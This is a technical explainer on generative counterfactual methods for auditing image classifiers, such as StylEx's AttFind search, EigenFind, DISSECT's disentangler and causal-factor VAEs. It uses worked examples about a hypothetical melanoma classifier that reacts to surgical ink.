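In the formula for s_j, every style coordinate can depend on C(x), and a coordinate with a large weight u_j will rise and fall with the classifier's output across the training images. The generator could learn to use such a coordinate for everything that distinguishes melanoma photographs from the rest, including darker moles, ragged borders and ink. Raising that coordinate would then change all of these features at once, just as moving along the single path of progressive exaggeration does.

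A coordinate acts as a general class control only if the generator has learned to draw several properties from that one channel. Dependence on C(x) does not guarantee this. In the code for the chest X-ray version, CAMP-eXplain-AI's *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), the coordinate search adds a shift to one style value after the affine map and leaves w and the class label unchanged. In the formula, this is equivalent to changing b_j for a single j, so all other coordinates keep their values, including those that also depend on C(x).

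An auditor could test for this by keeping w fixed and replacing only C(x), for example by pairing a melanoma's logits with a harmless mole's code. This would move every coordinate that depends on C(x) and show what the generator associates with the class, though the image might look odd because the generator never receives mismatched inputs in training. The auditor would then move one coordinate alone and use separate detectors to measure darkness, border shape and ink in both images. If the single coordinate reproduced most of the changes, it would be a class control. *Explaining in Style* does not report such a test.

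Indirect evidence suggests that the top coordinates for the original classifiers control specific features rather than the class as a whole. A coordinate that controlled the whole class should strongly affect the classifier and so rank near the top. The supplement to *Explaining in Style* names the top eight coordinates for perceived gender, and all are specific: stubble, moustache, lipstick, eyebrow thickness, nose width, eye makeup, bangs and raised eyebrows. Ordinary viewers also tended to agree on what they saw. The supplement prints six viewers' answers for one coordinate of the age classifier, and all six mention glasses.

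But viewers in the study had to name the "single most prominent attribute" in one to four words. Someone who saw glasses appear while the skin aged slightly would still have answered "glasses". Singla and colleagues' crowd workers rarely noticed a change of gender even when the question mentioned it, so viewers here could easily have missed a weaker second change.

In the medical work, Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048 of their 5,952 coordinates, which belong to the generator's earliest layers, because they tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. Some of the remaining coordinates made changes that the experts could see but not describe clearly. Such a coordinate might mix several properties or control one that medicine has no name for.

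Lang and colleagues also developed a partial check, using a classifier that predicts the condition of interest, the patient's sex, and whether the patient is over 60. The generator receives all of these outputs, and its classifier loss covers them all. After training, the researchers measure whether a coordinate that affects the predicted condition also affects predicted sex or age. This can reveal a connection only to a property that the researchers chose to include, so it would miss an unsuspected one such as ink. A coordinate that affects two outputs may also change only one thing in the picture. For example, one coordinate raised the predictions of both low hemoglobin and female sex, and the change that the experts saw was thicker, denser eyeliner.

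## How are the top-ranked coordinates selected?

*Explaining in Style* ranks a trained generator's style coordinates using the AttFind search, which tests how much each coordinate changes the classifier's logit. The older method by Wu and colleagues doesn't test this, so it can rank coordinates highly when they merely correlate with the label.

### One round of AttFind

AttFind runs separately for each class. To find what raises the melanoma score, an auditor starts with a set X of images that the classifier does not label as melanoma. For each image x, each coordinate s and each direction d (up or down), AttFind computes

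Δ[x, s, d] = C_y(x̃) − C_y(x),

where C_y is the logit for the target class y and x̃ is the image after coordinate s has moved in direction d. It then averages the changes over all the images in X:

Δ̄[s, d] = (1/|X|) Σ_x Δ[x, s, d].

If moving a coordinate raises the average score in both directions, AttFind sets both of its averages to zero. Moving such a coordinate either way may just distort the mole, and the classifier may score distorted moles as melanoma. This filter can also exclude a real cue. For example, if a chest X-ray classifier gave higher disease scores to both very dark and very bright images, the filter would exclude a brightness coordinate.

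AttFind then selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average. It removes every image whose logit this change raised by more than a threshold t, because one coordinate is enough to "explain" those images. It then recomputes the averages over the remaining images, so a coordinate that the filter excluded in one round can return in a later one.

The article's text and pseudocode give different conditions for ending the search. In the text, the search ends when no images are left or when it has found M coordinates. The pseudocode continues while there are fewer than M coordinates *or* some images are left, so it would stop only after reaching both limits. If the images ran out first, the next round would average over an empty set, which is impossible. Changing "or" to "and" would make the pseudocode match the text, and is almost certainly what was intended.

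### An example with four images

Removing the explained images can change which coordinates make the list. Suppose three coordinates raise the melanoma logits of four images by these amounts:

| Coordinate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean of all four | Mean of images 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.40 | 0.05 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.35 | 0.10 |
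| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.78 | 1.50 |

Ranking by mean effect over all four images puts A first and B second. AttFind also selects A first. With a threshold of 1 logit, A explains images 1 and 2, so AttFind removes them. On the other two images, C has an average effect of 1.50 and B only 0.10, so AttFind selects C second. C explains both remaining images, and the search ends.

If coordinate A darkens the center of the mole and coordinate B darkens its edge, an auditor would learn little more from both than from A alone. Coordinate C might make the border more ragged, which affects the classifier's output on images where darkening has almost no effect. In this case, removing the images already explained gives a more varied list of coordinates.

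However, AttFind compares only the sizes of the effects, so it would also leave out B if B added surgical ink. The ink would raise the melanoma score by 2.8 and 2.4 logits on two images, but darkening the mole already explains those images. Even with a limit of ten coordinates, AttFind would not select B, because the search stops once every image has been explained. An auditor looking for shortcuts should therefore keep the full table of effects and inspect the strong coordinates that AttFind did not select.

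### The cost of trying every coordinate

The search is simple but slow. Based on the layer sizes that Wu and colleagues list, a StyleGAN2 generator for images of 256 by 256 pixels has 5,760 style coordinates, excluding those that affect only color. Changing each coordinate in two directions on 1,000 images produces 11.5 million edited images. Each requires one pass through the generator and one through the classifier, and the original images add only 1,000 classifier passes.

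The pseudocode puts these passes inside the main loop, so a literal implementation could need up to 115 million of each to select ten coordinates. The edits do not depend on which coordinates AttFind has already selected, so a program can instead compute all the effects once, store them and reuse them in every round.

Van de Geijn and colleagues needed about a minute to search for the attributes of a single image of only 32 by 32 pixels. At that rate, 1,000 images would take about 17 hours.

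Atad and colleagues shortened the search with a procedure called EigenFind, which they applied to chest X-ray classifiers. It uses principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in the generator's StyleSpace. Each direction combines many style coordinates. EigenFind tests only the top eight directions, both positive and negative, and ranks them by their average effect on the logit. It then goes down the ranking and removes the X-rays whose label each direction flips.

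On 600 X-rays for each disease, this cut the search time from 12 hours to 5 minutes on the same type of graphics processor. The share of X-rays for which the search found a label-flipping edit stayed at 94% for atelectasis, but fell from 96% to 95% for cardiomegaly and from 94% to 91% for pleural effusion.

Atad and colleagues write that AttFind had to search 3,040 coordinates at their image size, excluding the color coordinates. This may be a mix-up, since 3,040 is the number of color coordinates in a generator for 1,024-pixel images. If their generator had the standard layer sizes, AttFind would have had to search 5,760. The measured times do not depend on this figure.

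EigenFind separates attributes less cleanly than StyleSpace. When radiologists viewed ten healthy X-rays edited along the three strongest directions for each disease, every direction produced at least two of the features on their list. For each disease, at least one feature appeared in all three directions. EigenFind computes its averages only once, so removing X-rays does not change the ranking. In the example with four images, it would rank the coordinates in the order A, B, C.

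The eight directions come from the generator alone, without the classifier's output. A small mark such as ink may account for too little of the image variation to be captured by them, even if it strongly affects the classifier.

### Explaining a single image

AttFind's list applies to a whole class, but a doctor may want to know why the classifier called one particular mole a melanoma. *Explaining in Style* offers two ways to choose attributes for a single image. One of them, independent selection, changes each attribute separately and returns the ones that most affect the classifier's output for that image.

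Van de Geijn and colleagues tried this with the classifier for perceived age. Averaged over 250 faces, the top four attributes were skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair color. For one face, the top five were glasses, white hair, neck coverage, a receding hairline and shiny white hair. Two of these involve white hair, and Independent selection has no step to remove such near-duplicates.

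The two descriptions of StylEx differ on which coordinates to try. In *Explaining in Style*, Independent selection searches the attributes StylEx has already found. Lang and Mosseri instead describe searching every coordinate for the given image and repeating the search over many images to get the list for the class. With 5,760 coordinates, the full search takes 11,520 edits per image. It can find a cue that affects the given image but few others, which a search limited to the class list would miss.

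Sometimes no single attribute flips the decision. Subset selection starts with the attribute that has the largest effect on the image and keeps that change in place. It then tests the remaining attributes on the edited image, adds the most influential one, and repeats this until the classifier's decision flips. This is a greedy search, which makes the best choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones. With ten attributes, it needs at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 trials, while testing every combination would take up to 1,023.

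In *Explaining in Style*, changing three attributes of a sick leaf together flipped the classifier's decision, though each change alone shifted the probability of "healthy" only slightly. This is easier to understand in logits. Suppose a leaf starts with a 2% probability of being healthy and each change adds 1.4 logits. One change raises the probability to only 8%, but all three raise it to 58%.

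If the effects simply add up, as they do here, the greedy search finds the smallest set of changes that flips the decision. It may miss that set when the effect of one change depends on another.

### The 0.15 rule in the medical study

Lang and colleagues replaced the average with a count for their medical classifiers. They used 1,000 images for each classifier, 500 from each class, and raised and lowered each coordinate by four standard deviations. They then counted the images in each class for which the classifier's prediction changed by more than 0.15. A coordinate passed if the count was more than 50 in both classes (about 10%) or more than 100 in one class (about 20%).

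Scaling by the standard deviation makes the steps comparable. If one coordinate usually varies by 0.1 and another by 10, adding 1 to both would be an extreme change for the first and hardly any change for the second.

Lang and colleagues also required that if raising a coordinate increased the probability of one class, lowering it increased the probability of the other. They used this consistency filter to exclude coordinates that produced unrealistic images and unreliable predictions.

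Counting images prevents a few badly distorted ones with huge logit changes from pushing a coordinate up the list. But raising a probability from 50% to 65% takes a logit change of only 0.62, while raising it from 2% to 17% takes 2.3. The rule therefore favors coordinates that affect borderline images and may miss cues behind confident decisions.

The rule does not remove explained images, so it can keep several coordinates that affect the same images. In the example with four images, suppose that every change above 1 logit also changes the probability by more than 0.15. Coordinates A, B and C would each affect half of the images, and all three would pass. Unlike AttFind's list, this one would include B if B added ink, but it would also include B if B only darkened the edge of the mole.

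One expert in each field then selected attributes for the panel discussion, considering whether each change was clear, redundant or physiologically plausible. Using plausibility as a criterion risks excluding shortcuts such as surgical ink, which is not a physiological change. Some nonphysiological cues still reached the panel, including eyeliner and the exposure of chest X-rays.

The length of the list is a poor measure of how many cues a classifier uses, because Lang and colleagues adjusted the 10% cutoff by hand for each classifier until about ten attributes remained. A classifier with three cues and one with 30 could therefore both end up with a list of about ten.

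A more recent method ranks candidates by how many decisions they flip. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) applies this to a ready-made dictionary of directions, which avoids training a new generator for each classifier. The method first tests in the latent space whether an edit flips the decision, and generates an image only if it does.

Counting flips excludes directions that look important on average but never change a decision. It can also exclude weak cues that matter in combination. If all four images in the earlier example started at −2 logits, A and B would each flip two of them and C would flip none.

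### How the settings affect the ranking

The step size can change how the coordinates rank. Suppose one coordinate adds 1.0 logit when raised by one standard deviation but only 1.2 when raised by four, because its effect levels off. Another adds 0.4 logits for every standard deviation. The first ranks higher at one standard deviation, but at four the second adds 1.6 logits and ranks higher.

Four standard deviations is also a large step. If a coordinate's values follow a normal distribution, only about one image in 16,000 lies that far from the mean in either direction. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can produce unrealistic images. The classifier may respond differently to these than to ordinary photographs.

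For a rare cue, however, the same rule can make the step too small. Suppose a coordinate equals 1 in the 2% of training photographs that contain ink and 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.14, so a step of four standard deviations adds only 0.56, about half the difference between photographs with and without ink. If half of the photographs contained ink, the step would be 2, twice that difference. Scaling by the standard deviation therefore makes the test weaker for the rare shortcuts that an auditor is least likely to know about.

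AttFind's selection also depends on its threshold. In the example, AttFind selects A and then C with a threshold of 1 logit. With a threshold of 3 logits or more, no image counts as explained after the first round, so it selects A and then B, as a ranking by the mean would.

The pseudocode specifies the direction of each step but not its size, and van de Geijn and colleagues found that the article omits details of the experimental setup. An auditor should repeat the search with several step sizes and thresholds and put more trust in the coordinates that stay near the top of the ranking.

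### Cues that the search can miss

Ranking coordinates by their average effect can miss a cue that has a large effect on only a few images. If a coordinate adds 3 to the logit on 20 of 1,000 images and nothing on the others, its mean effect is 0.06. A coordinate that adds 0.1 to the logit on every image would rank higher, even if it never changed a decision.

Removing explained images helps in this case. If other coordinates explained 900 images but none of these 20, the mean effect on the remaining 100 would be 0.6. The rare cue could then rank first, unless the search had already reached its limit of M coordinates. The cue could not pass the 0.15 rule, because 20 images are too few in either class.

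AttFind can also miss cues that work only together. Suppose a classifier treats ink as a sign of melanoma only when the mole is dark. On a pale mole, adding ink has no effect and darkening the mole adds 0.2 logits, but making both changes adds 3. AttFind changes one coordinate at a time, always starting from the unedited image, so it never tests the combination. It can still find the ink if enough of the images already show dark moles.

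Subset selection tests combinations, but only by adding one coordinate at a time to those already selected. It would detect the effect of ink on the pale mole only after selecting the darkening, which might never happen if other attributes had larger effects. Testing every pair would avoid this problem, but 5,760 coordinates form 16.6 million pairs. With two directions for each coordinate, that would take 66 million edits for a single image.

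A single cue may also be spread over several coordinates. Wu and colleagues found that some facial attributes, including "young", have no single controlling coordinate, and they left the search for directions that combine several coordinates to future work. If a classifier relied on such an attribute, AttFind might find only a few coordinates, each with a small part of the effect.

EigenFind's directions change many coordinates together and could capture a cue of this kind. The gradient method of Li and colleagues could too, but a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, so it could still miss the combination of ink and a dark mole.

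### Selecting and testing on the same images

Some coordinates rank high partly by chance. Suppose none of the 5,760 coordinates had a real effect and the changes in the logit varied randomly between images, with a standard deviation of 1. If the 11,520 averages were independent, the largest would still be about 0.12 logits with 1,000 images and about 0.78 with 25. AttFind has fewer images left in each round, so chance can affect its later selections more.

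If the auditor measures the coordinates' effects on the same images used to select them, the results will tend to be too high. The usual remedy is to select the coordinates on one set of images and measure their effects on another. *Explaining in Style* tests how often changing the top coordinates flips the classifier's decision on 1,000 randomly chosen images, but does not specify whether AttFind used those same images to select the coordinates.

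EigenFind ranks its directions and counts the flips on the same X-rays, which can inflate the count. Chance is less likely to inflate EigenFind's count than AttFind's, because EigenFind chooses from only eight directions and AttFind from thousands of coordinates. Any inflation in the comparison by Atad and colleagues would therefore probably favor AttFind.

Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt StylEx in different software, reran AttFind, and reproduced the age classifier's top four attributes. But they used the original generator's trained weights, so the result mainly shows that the published procedure works as described. It doesn't show whether a newly trained generator would give the same top four.

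## How can a generator be trained to keep several cues apart?

DISSECT trains the generator to separate the cues, whereas StylEx relies on StyleGAN2 to separate them and searches for them after training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built DISSECT from progressive exaggeration by giving the generator a concept number as a second input and adding a network whose loss rises when two concepts produce similar edits. With a melanoma classifier, concept 1 might then darken the mole and concept 2 might add surgical ink, each raising the melanoma probability on its own.

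### A target and a concept number

Let K be the number of concepts the user requests and G the encoder and generator together. For an image x, a target probability t and a concept number k, the edited image is

x̄_k = G(x, t, k),

and the classifier's output f(x̄_k) should be close to t for every k.

As in progressive exaggeration, the target is one of a few fixed levels. The input encodes it as a grid with N + 1 rows for the levels and K columns for the concepts. One cell contains a 1 and all the others contain 0. With N = 10 and K = 2, the user requests a probability of 0.73 through concept 2 by putting the 1 in the second column of the row for 0.7. Moving the 1 along the column gives a concept traversal. Moving it to the other column should give a different picture with about the same probability.

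Most of the losses come from progressive exaggeration. The classifier loss is now

L_f = −t ln f(x̄_k) − (1 − t) ln(1 − f(x̄_k)).

This differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence only by an amount that depends on t, which the generator can't change, so the two train the generator in the same way. The reconstruction and cycle losses now average over all K concepts, so the generator has to learn to undo each concept's edits using that same concept. In the published formulas, the discriminator does not receive the concept number.

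Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the system with only these losses EPE-mod, after the initials of *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*. It can produce K different paths across the decision boundary, but none of its losses rewards making them different. Suppose both concepts darken the mole in the same way. Both edits reach the target, look realistic and can be reversed, so the losses are no higher than if concept 2 added ink instead. The generator can therefore ignore the concept number, and in the experiments EPE-mod's concepts did converge on a single change.

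### The disentangler

DISSECT adds a disentangler network, R, to EPE-mod. R receives a before-and-after pair of images and estimates which concept produced the change. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the training program sets the concept number.

Let x̃_k = G(x̄_k, f(x), k) be the edited image after the same concept has returned it to its original probability. If R_k is the probability that the disentangler gives to the correct concept, the cross-entropy loss for one image is

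L_r = −ln R_k(x, x̄_k) − ln R_k(x̄_k, x̃_k).

The first term covers the edit and the second covers its reversal. Adding ink and removing it should therefore count as the same concept.

If concepts 1 and 2 darken the mole identically, their pairs are the same, and the disentangler can do no better than give each concept a probability of 0.5. Each term is then ln 2, or 0.69, and the loss is 1.39. If concept 2 adds ink instead, the disentangler can learn to give the correct concept a probability of, say, 0.99, and the loss falls to 0.02. The other losses can be equally low in both cases, so this difference pushes the generator away from duplicate concepts.

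The generator and the disentangler both learn to reduce this loss, whereas the generator and the discriminator work against each other. For the best possible disentangler, the average of each term is

ln K − I(k; pair),

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which seeing the pair reduces uncertainty about the concept number. Copies give no information, and perfectly recognizable edits give ln K. Training with the disentangler therefore increases the information that the visible change carries about the concept number.

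The published loss doesn't make clear what stops the disentangler from giving every concept a high probability. Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that the disentangler can return probabilities near 0 for all concepts when an image hasn't changed, which requires K separate yes-or-no outputs. But the formula rewards only a high probability for the correct concept, so a disentangler with separate outputs could reach a loss of zero by returning 1 for every concept. The formula works if the K probabilities must add up to 1, or if another term penalizes high probabilities for the wrong concepts.

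The weight of the disentangler loss also matters. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inspected generated samples and learning curves after 30,000 training batches, then chose a weight of 10 for simple 3D shapes and 2 for faces and synthetic skin lesions. On faces, a weight of 10 ruined the images and nearly eliminated the correlation between the requested and actual probabilities.

### Edits can look different and still share a cue

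The disentangler only has to recognize the concept from the pair of images. It does not check whether each concept changes just one property or whether the property that makes an edit recognizable affects the classifier.

Suppose concept 1 darkens the mole and concept 2 darkens it and adds ink. The ink is enough to identify concept 2, so the disentangler loss can be close to zero even though both concepts use darkness. The loss could also be close to zero if concept 2 darkened the mole and slightly changed the skin tone. The classifier might ignore skin tone, but a viewer could mistake it for a cue. The reconstruction and GAN losses discourage unnecessary changes, but a small one may add less to the total loss than two identical concepts would.

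Two concepts can also change the same property in different ways. In a test with a classifier that detected red objects, DISSECT sometimes produced one concept that turned the object orange and another that turned it violet. The two edits are easy to tell apart, but both work by removing the red.

The classifier loss can even favor concepts that mix cues, because it requires each concept to reach every target probability on its own. Suppose ink adds at most 1.0 to the logit. Raising the probability from 0.23 to 0.73 takes an increase of about 2.2, so ink alone isn't enough, and training would push the generator to get the other 1.2 from a second cue, such as a darker mole. This could explain why one concept that DISSECT found in synthetic skin images changed both surgical markings and color, although nobody has tested this explanation. StylEx has no such requirement, so a style coordinate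 with a weak effect can remain separate.

### Factors that should and should not matter

An earlier method, from *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020), divides the latent code into K factors α, which should influence the classifier, and L factors β, which should help draw the image without influencing the classifier. With a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, α came to control the strokes that turn one digit into the other, while β controlled features such as thickness and slant.

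The generator is part of a variational autoencoder, or VAE. The encoder turns an image into a range of likely codes, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that range. Training also keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, in which the factors are independent.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train the generator to maximize

I(α; Y) + λ · D,

where Y is the classifier's output, D measures how closely the generated images match the real ones, and λ sets the balance between the two. The mutual information can also be written as

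I(α; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | α),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class and H(Y | α) is the uncertainty that remains once α is known. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 for "8" at half of the values of α and 0.1 at the other half. The uncertainty falls from 0.69 nats to 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. A factor that changes only the slant, without affecting the output, has a mutual information of zero.

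Training tends to move everything the classifier uses into α, even though the objective has no separate penalty for the influence of β. If changing β altered the class while α stayed fixed, H(Y | α) would be higher and the objective lower.

Mutual information normally measures association, not causation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that in their model, mutual information equals the information flow, a measure of causal influence, because α and β are independent. They caution that the causal reading depends on the model's assumptions.

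Moving the cues into α does not separate them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and data that vary equally in all directions, a single causal factor aligns with the direction in which the classifier's output rises fastest. If the melanoma logit were the darkness of the mole plus the amount of ink, that factor would increase both equally, producing the same mixed path as progressive exaggeration. The other factor would darken the mole while removing ink, which would leave the logit unchanged.

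Allowing two causal factors would not solve the problem in this example, because the objective measures the combined influence of all the α factors. A darkness factor and an ink factor therefore score no better than any other pair of perpendicular directions.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also studied a classifier that gives a high probability only when two conditions hold. With a small λ, the two causal factors were nearly identical, both pointing toward the region where both conditions were true. With a larger λ, they were closer to perpendicular, because the generator then had to match data in which the two properties varied independently. Matching real photographs may not separate the factors this way. If dark moles usually appear with ink, a generator could match the data well while using one factor for both.

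### Tests on small images

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested their method on 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). On the clothing images, randomly changing one of the causal factors clearly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while changing one of the other factors had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the method separated relevant factors from irrelevant ones, at least in simple images.

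The method has no fixed size limit, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues advise users to choose a generator with enough capacity for their data. But VAEs often produce blurry images, which is why Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose a GAN for DISSECT. Blurring could erase small cues such as hard exudates. The tests on digits and clothes also do not show whether the method would work on retinal photographs.

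### Adding the classifier's gradient to autoencoders

Before settling on the comparisons for DISSECT, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to adapt VAEs that other researchers had designed to separate factors: β-VAE, Annealed-VAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE. They wanted the first K of the M latent dimensions to influence the classifier and the rest to cover everything else in the image. To do this, they added a term based on the classifier's gradient to the training loss:

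λ · (1/K) Σ_{k≤K} ∂f(x)/∂z_k.

Here ∂f(x)/∂z_k is the rate at which the probability changes with dimension k. Minimizing the term makes these rates strongly negative for the first K dimensions, so lowering one of them should raise the probability.

The DISSECT appendix lists seven versions of the term. Some also penalize the absolute or squared gradient in the remaining M − K dimensions. Others penalize only those dimensions, or use the ratio between their gradients and the gradients in the first K.

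Moving along a single dimension still rarely raised the probability steadily, and the term still affected the supposedly irrelevant dimensions in much the same way as the first K. The dimensions became strongly correlated, although these autoencoders are supposed to keep them uncorrelated.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not say why. One likely reason for the first problem is that a gradient describes only the effect of a very small step. For example, a probability that changes at a rate of 5 per unit will move by only 0.05 if the slope flattens after 0.01 units. DISSECT's classifier loss avoids this by testing the finished edit. This reason doesn't explain why the other dimensions changed too.

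Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared DISSECT with the conditional subspace VAE (CSVAE), which splits its latent dimensions into two groups. The dimensions in w hold information associated with the label, and those in z hold the rest. To explain a classifier, they used its predictions as the labels. A helper network learns to predict the label from z, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. This removes information about the label from z but does not separate the dimensions of w from one another.

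CSVAE needs only the classifier's predictions on real images, so auditors could use it on a commercial product that doesn't provide gradients. But none of its losses measures how the classifier responds to the edited images, and the edits changed the classifier's prediction much less reliably than DISSECT's did.

### DISCOVER and later methods

DISCOVER uses separate latent dimensions to explain a classifier that distinguishes images of in vitro fertilization embryos with good morphology, or visible structure, from those with poor morphology. Oded Rotem conceived and developed the method, according to Medical Xpress (2024). A 2026 review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, describes it as combining separated latent dimensions, counterfactual edits along them, and SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. An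 embryologist can look at an edit along one dimension and try to name what changed.

The review also compares the original classifier, which had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93, with one that uses only the latent features, which had an AUC of 0.92. An AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good embryo higher than a randomly chosen poor one. The latent features therefore keep almost all the information needed to grade the embryos. This does not prove that the original classifier uses the same features, since two classifiers can be equally accurate while relying on different cues. A high AUC also does not show that each dimension controls only one property.

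*DiffEx* (2025) pursues the same goal with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. It explains classifiers of microscope images, where differences between cells can be too subtle to describe from a heatmap. DiffEx combines an image's latent code with the classifier's prediction, then uses contrastive learning to find distinct directions. Contrastive learning makes examples of the same kind more alike and examples of different kinds less alike. When the examples are edits, this has much the same purpose as DISSECT's disentangler, but DiffEx separates the directions only after the latent space has been built.

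*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) describes a more recent method that uses no classifier. A model based on StyleGAN2 is trained on two sets of images, such as healthy people and patients. It separates the factors that both sets share from those specific to each set, and creates counterfactual images by swapping only the specific factors. Earlier methods of this kind usually assumed that only one set had specific factors, while this one allows several in each.

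He and Gori avoid using the classifier because its shortcuts and errors can affect the counterfactual images, but an audit needs images that reveal those shortcuts. If ink is more common in melanoma photographs, their model may identify it as specific to melanoma whether or not a particular classifier responds to it. The method is better suited to finding possible shortcuts in the training data, which an auditor could then test on the classifier.

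### Choosing the number of concepts

The methods differ in what they keep apart and in what the user has to decide before training.

| Method | What training should separate | How | What the user fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPE-mod | Nothing, although it allows several paths | No loss for separation | Number of concepts |
| DISSECT | Each concept from the others | Disentangler | Number of concepts and weight of the disentangler loss |
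| Generative causal explanations (O'Shaughnessy and colleagues) | Factors the classifier uses from those it ignores | Mutual information with the classifier's output | Sizes of both groups and λ, found through repeated training |
| Autoencoders with the classifier's gradient | The first K dimensions from the rest | Gradient term | K, the total number of dimensions and the weight of the term |
| CSVAE | Dimensions that go with the label from the rest | Helper network that predicts the label | Sizes of both groups |

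In the DISSECT experiments, the number of concepts matched the number of cues that Ghandeharioun and colleagues had built into the data. They used two concepts for the 3D shapes, two for the faces and five for the skin lesions, which had four signs of melanoma plus surgical markings. An auditor of a real classifier would not know the right number.

If K is too small, DISSECT must leave out a cue or combine it with another. With two concepts and three cues, for example, it might learn to darken the mole and make its border ragged but never to add ink. This problem doesn't show up in the losses, because both concepts can still reach their targets and look different from each other.

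If K is too large, the disentangler loss can encourage false discoveries. Suppose the classifier uses only darkness and ink, but the auditor asks for three concepts. If the third concept copies the first, the lowest possible average for each term of the loss is (0.69 + 0.69 + 0)/3 = 0.46. The generator could bring that average close to zero by having the third concept darken the mole and add a freckle that the classifier ignores. The auditor would then see three different edits and might conclude that freckles affect the classifier's decision.

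Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest ranking the concepts by importance so users can focus on the most informative ones. One of their measures is the correlation between the requested and actual probabilities. This measures how well a concept controls the classifier's output, but not how much each visible change contributes. Training pushes every concept to follow the same targets, so a concept that darkens the mole and adds an irrelevant freckle could score as well as one that only darkens it.

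O'Shaughnessy and colleagues offer a procedure for choosing the number of factors. The user first trains the generator only to match the images and adds β factors until the match stops improving. The user then replaces β factors with α factors one at a time, increasing λ after each replacement until the images match the data about as well as before. When another α factor no longer increases the mutual information, the user returns to the previous settings.

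This procedure selected one α factor and seven β factors for the digits, and two α factors and four β factors for the clothes. λ was 0.05 in both cases. The digit classifier had two classes and the clothing classifier three, so each had one fewer α factor than classes. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because a two-class output is a single probability, and one factor that changes several cues together can carry most of the information about it. The procedure might therefore stop at one α factor for a melanoma classifier that uses ten cues.

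Other methods choose the number of concepts after training the generator. Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025) point out in *DifCluE* that changing this number in DISSECT means retraining the model. They train a diffusion autoencoder once, which gives each image one code for its main content and another for fine random detail. They then group the content codes into clusters and train a linear classifier to tell the clusters apart. The linear classifier's weights for each cluster give a direction for editing an image. Changing the number of clusters requires only regrouping the codes and training a new linear classifier.

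The user still has to choose the number of clusters, and a cluster of images need not correspond to a cue. If melanoma photographs fall into two groups mainly because clinics use different cameras, the directions might change the camera's color balance instead of anything the classifier uses. Jain and colleagues' method finds its directions using only class labels, so an auditor would have to run the edited images through the classifier to see which directions affect its output.

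*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses a ready-made dictionary of directions, so there is no need to guess the number of cues. One version has 6,144 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each image using only a few directions from a large set. As with EigenFind, the directions are learned without the classifier, so a rare shortcut may have no matching direction.

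## Are the discovered cues distinct from one another?

Ten discovered coordinates could represent ten different cues or repeat the same one. Calling cues "distinct" can mean that people can tell the changes apart, that a trained network can, or that the classifier uses the cues separately. One of these can be true without the others. People can easily tell surgical ink from a darker mole, for example, but a classifier might respond to the ink only when the mole is dark. A network might also tell two edits apart by a few pixels that no person would notice. StylEx tested distinctness with people and DISSECT tested it with a network, but neither tested whether the classifier uses the cues separately.

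### Matching and naming the changes

The StylEx study recruited viewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question in the matching task showed four animations, each of a picture changing as one style coordinate moved. The two on the left showed the same coordinate. One of the two on the right also showed that coordinate, and the other showed a different one. The viewer had to pick the match, so guessing would be right half the time.

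The researchers used the top six coordinates for each of four classifiers. For comparison, they used the top six that the older method of Wu and colleagues selected in a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier. *Explaining in Style* reports these shares of correct answers, with the spread after each:

| Classifier | StylEx | Wu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0% ± 4.7 | 78.3% ± 18.6 |
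| Perceived age | 98.3% ± 3.7 | 85.0% ± 9.5 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.6% ± 6.8 | 91.0% ± 8.1 |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% ± 5.0 | 65.0% ± 18.0 |

Guessing makes the differences look smaller than they are. If viewers recognize the match in a fraction r of questions and guess in the rest, their accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2. An accuracy of 93.3% then means they recognized 87% of the matches, while 65% means they recognized only 30%. On leaves, the two methods did equally well, although the older method's coordinates had little effect on the leaf classifier.

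The study's size is unclear because the supplement to *Explaining in Style* shows sample matching questions with ten viewers each and naming questions with five or six, but gives no total. Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the matching task with 30 people, who scored 94.0% for gender and 97.8% for age. They used animations from the published material and the original trained weights, so their replication confirms the result only with new viewers. Van der Vleuten and colleagues tested their own lower-resolution generators with 54 people and found the attributes distinct and identifiable "to a certain degree".

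A high average score doesn't rule out duplicate coordinates. Six coordinates form 15 pairs. Suppose two coordinates were exact copies, each pair came up equally often, and viewers answered correctly on all the other pairs. They would score 50% on one pair and 100% on 14, for an average of 96.7%, which is higher than the actual score for gender. Two pairs of copies would give 93.3%, the actual score for cats and dogs. The errors may well have been spread evenly across pairs, but only separate scores for each pair could show this.

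The published lists contain some near-duplicates. For the retinal classifier, which was not part of the user study, the top four attributes include "exudates" and "clustered exudates". The list for cats and dogs has "eye circumference" and "eye shape". AttFind makes such repeats less likely by removing images it has already explained, but it doesn't compare the pictures themselves.

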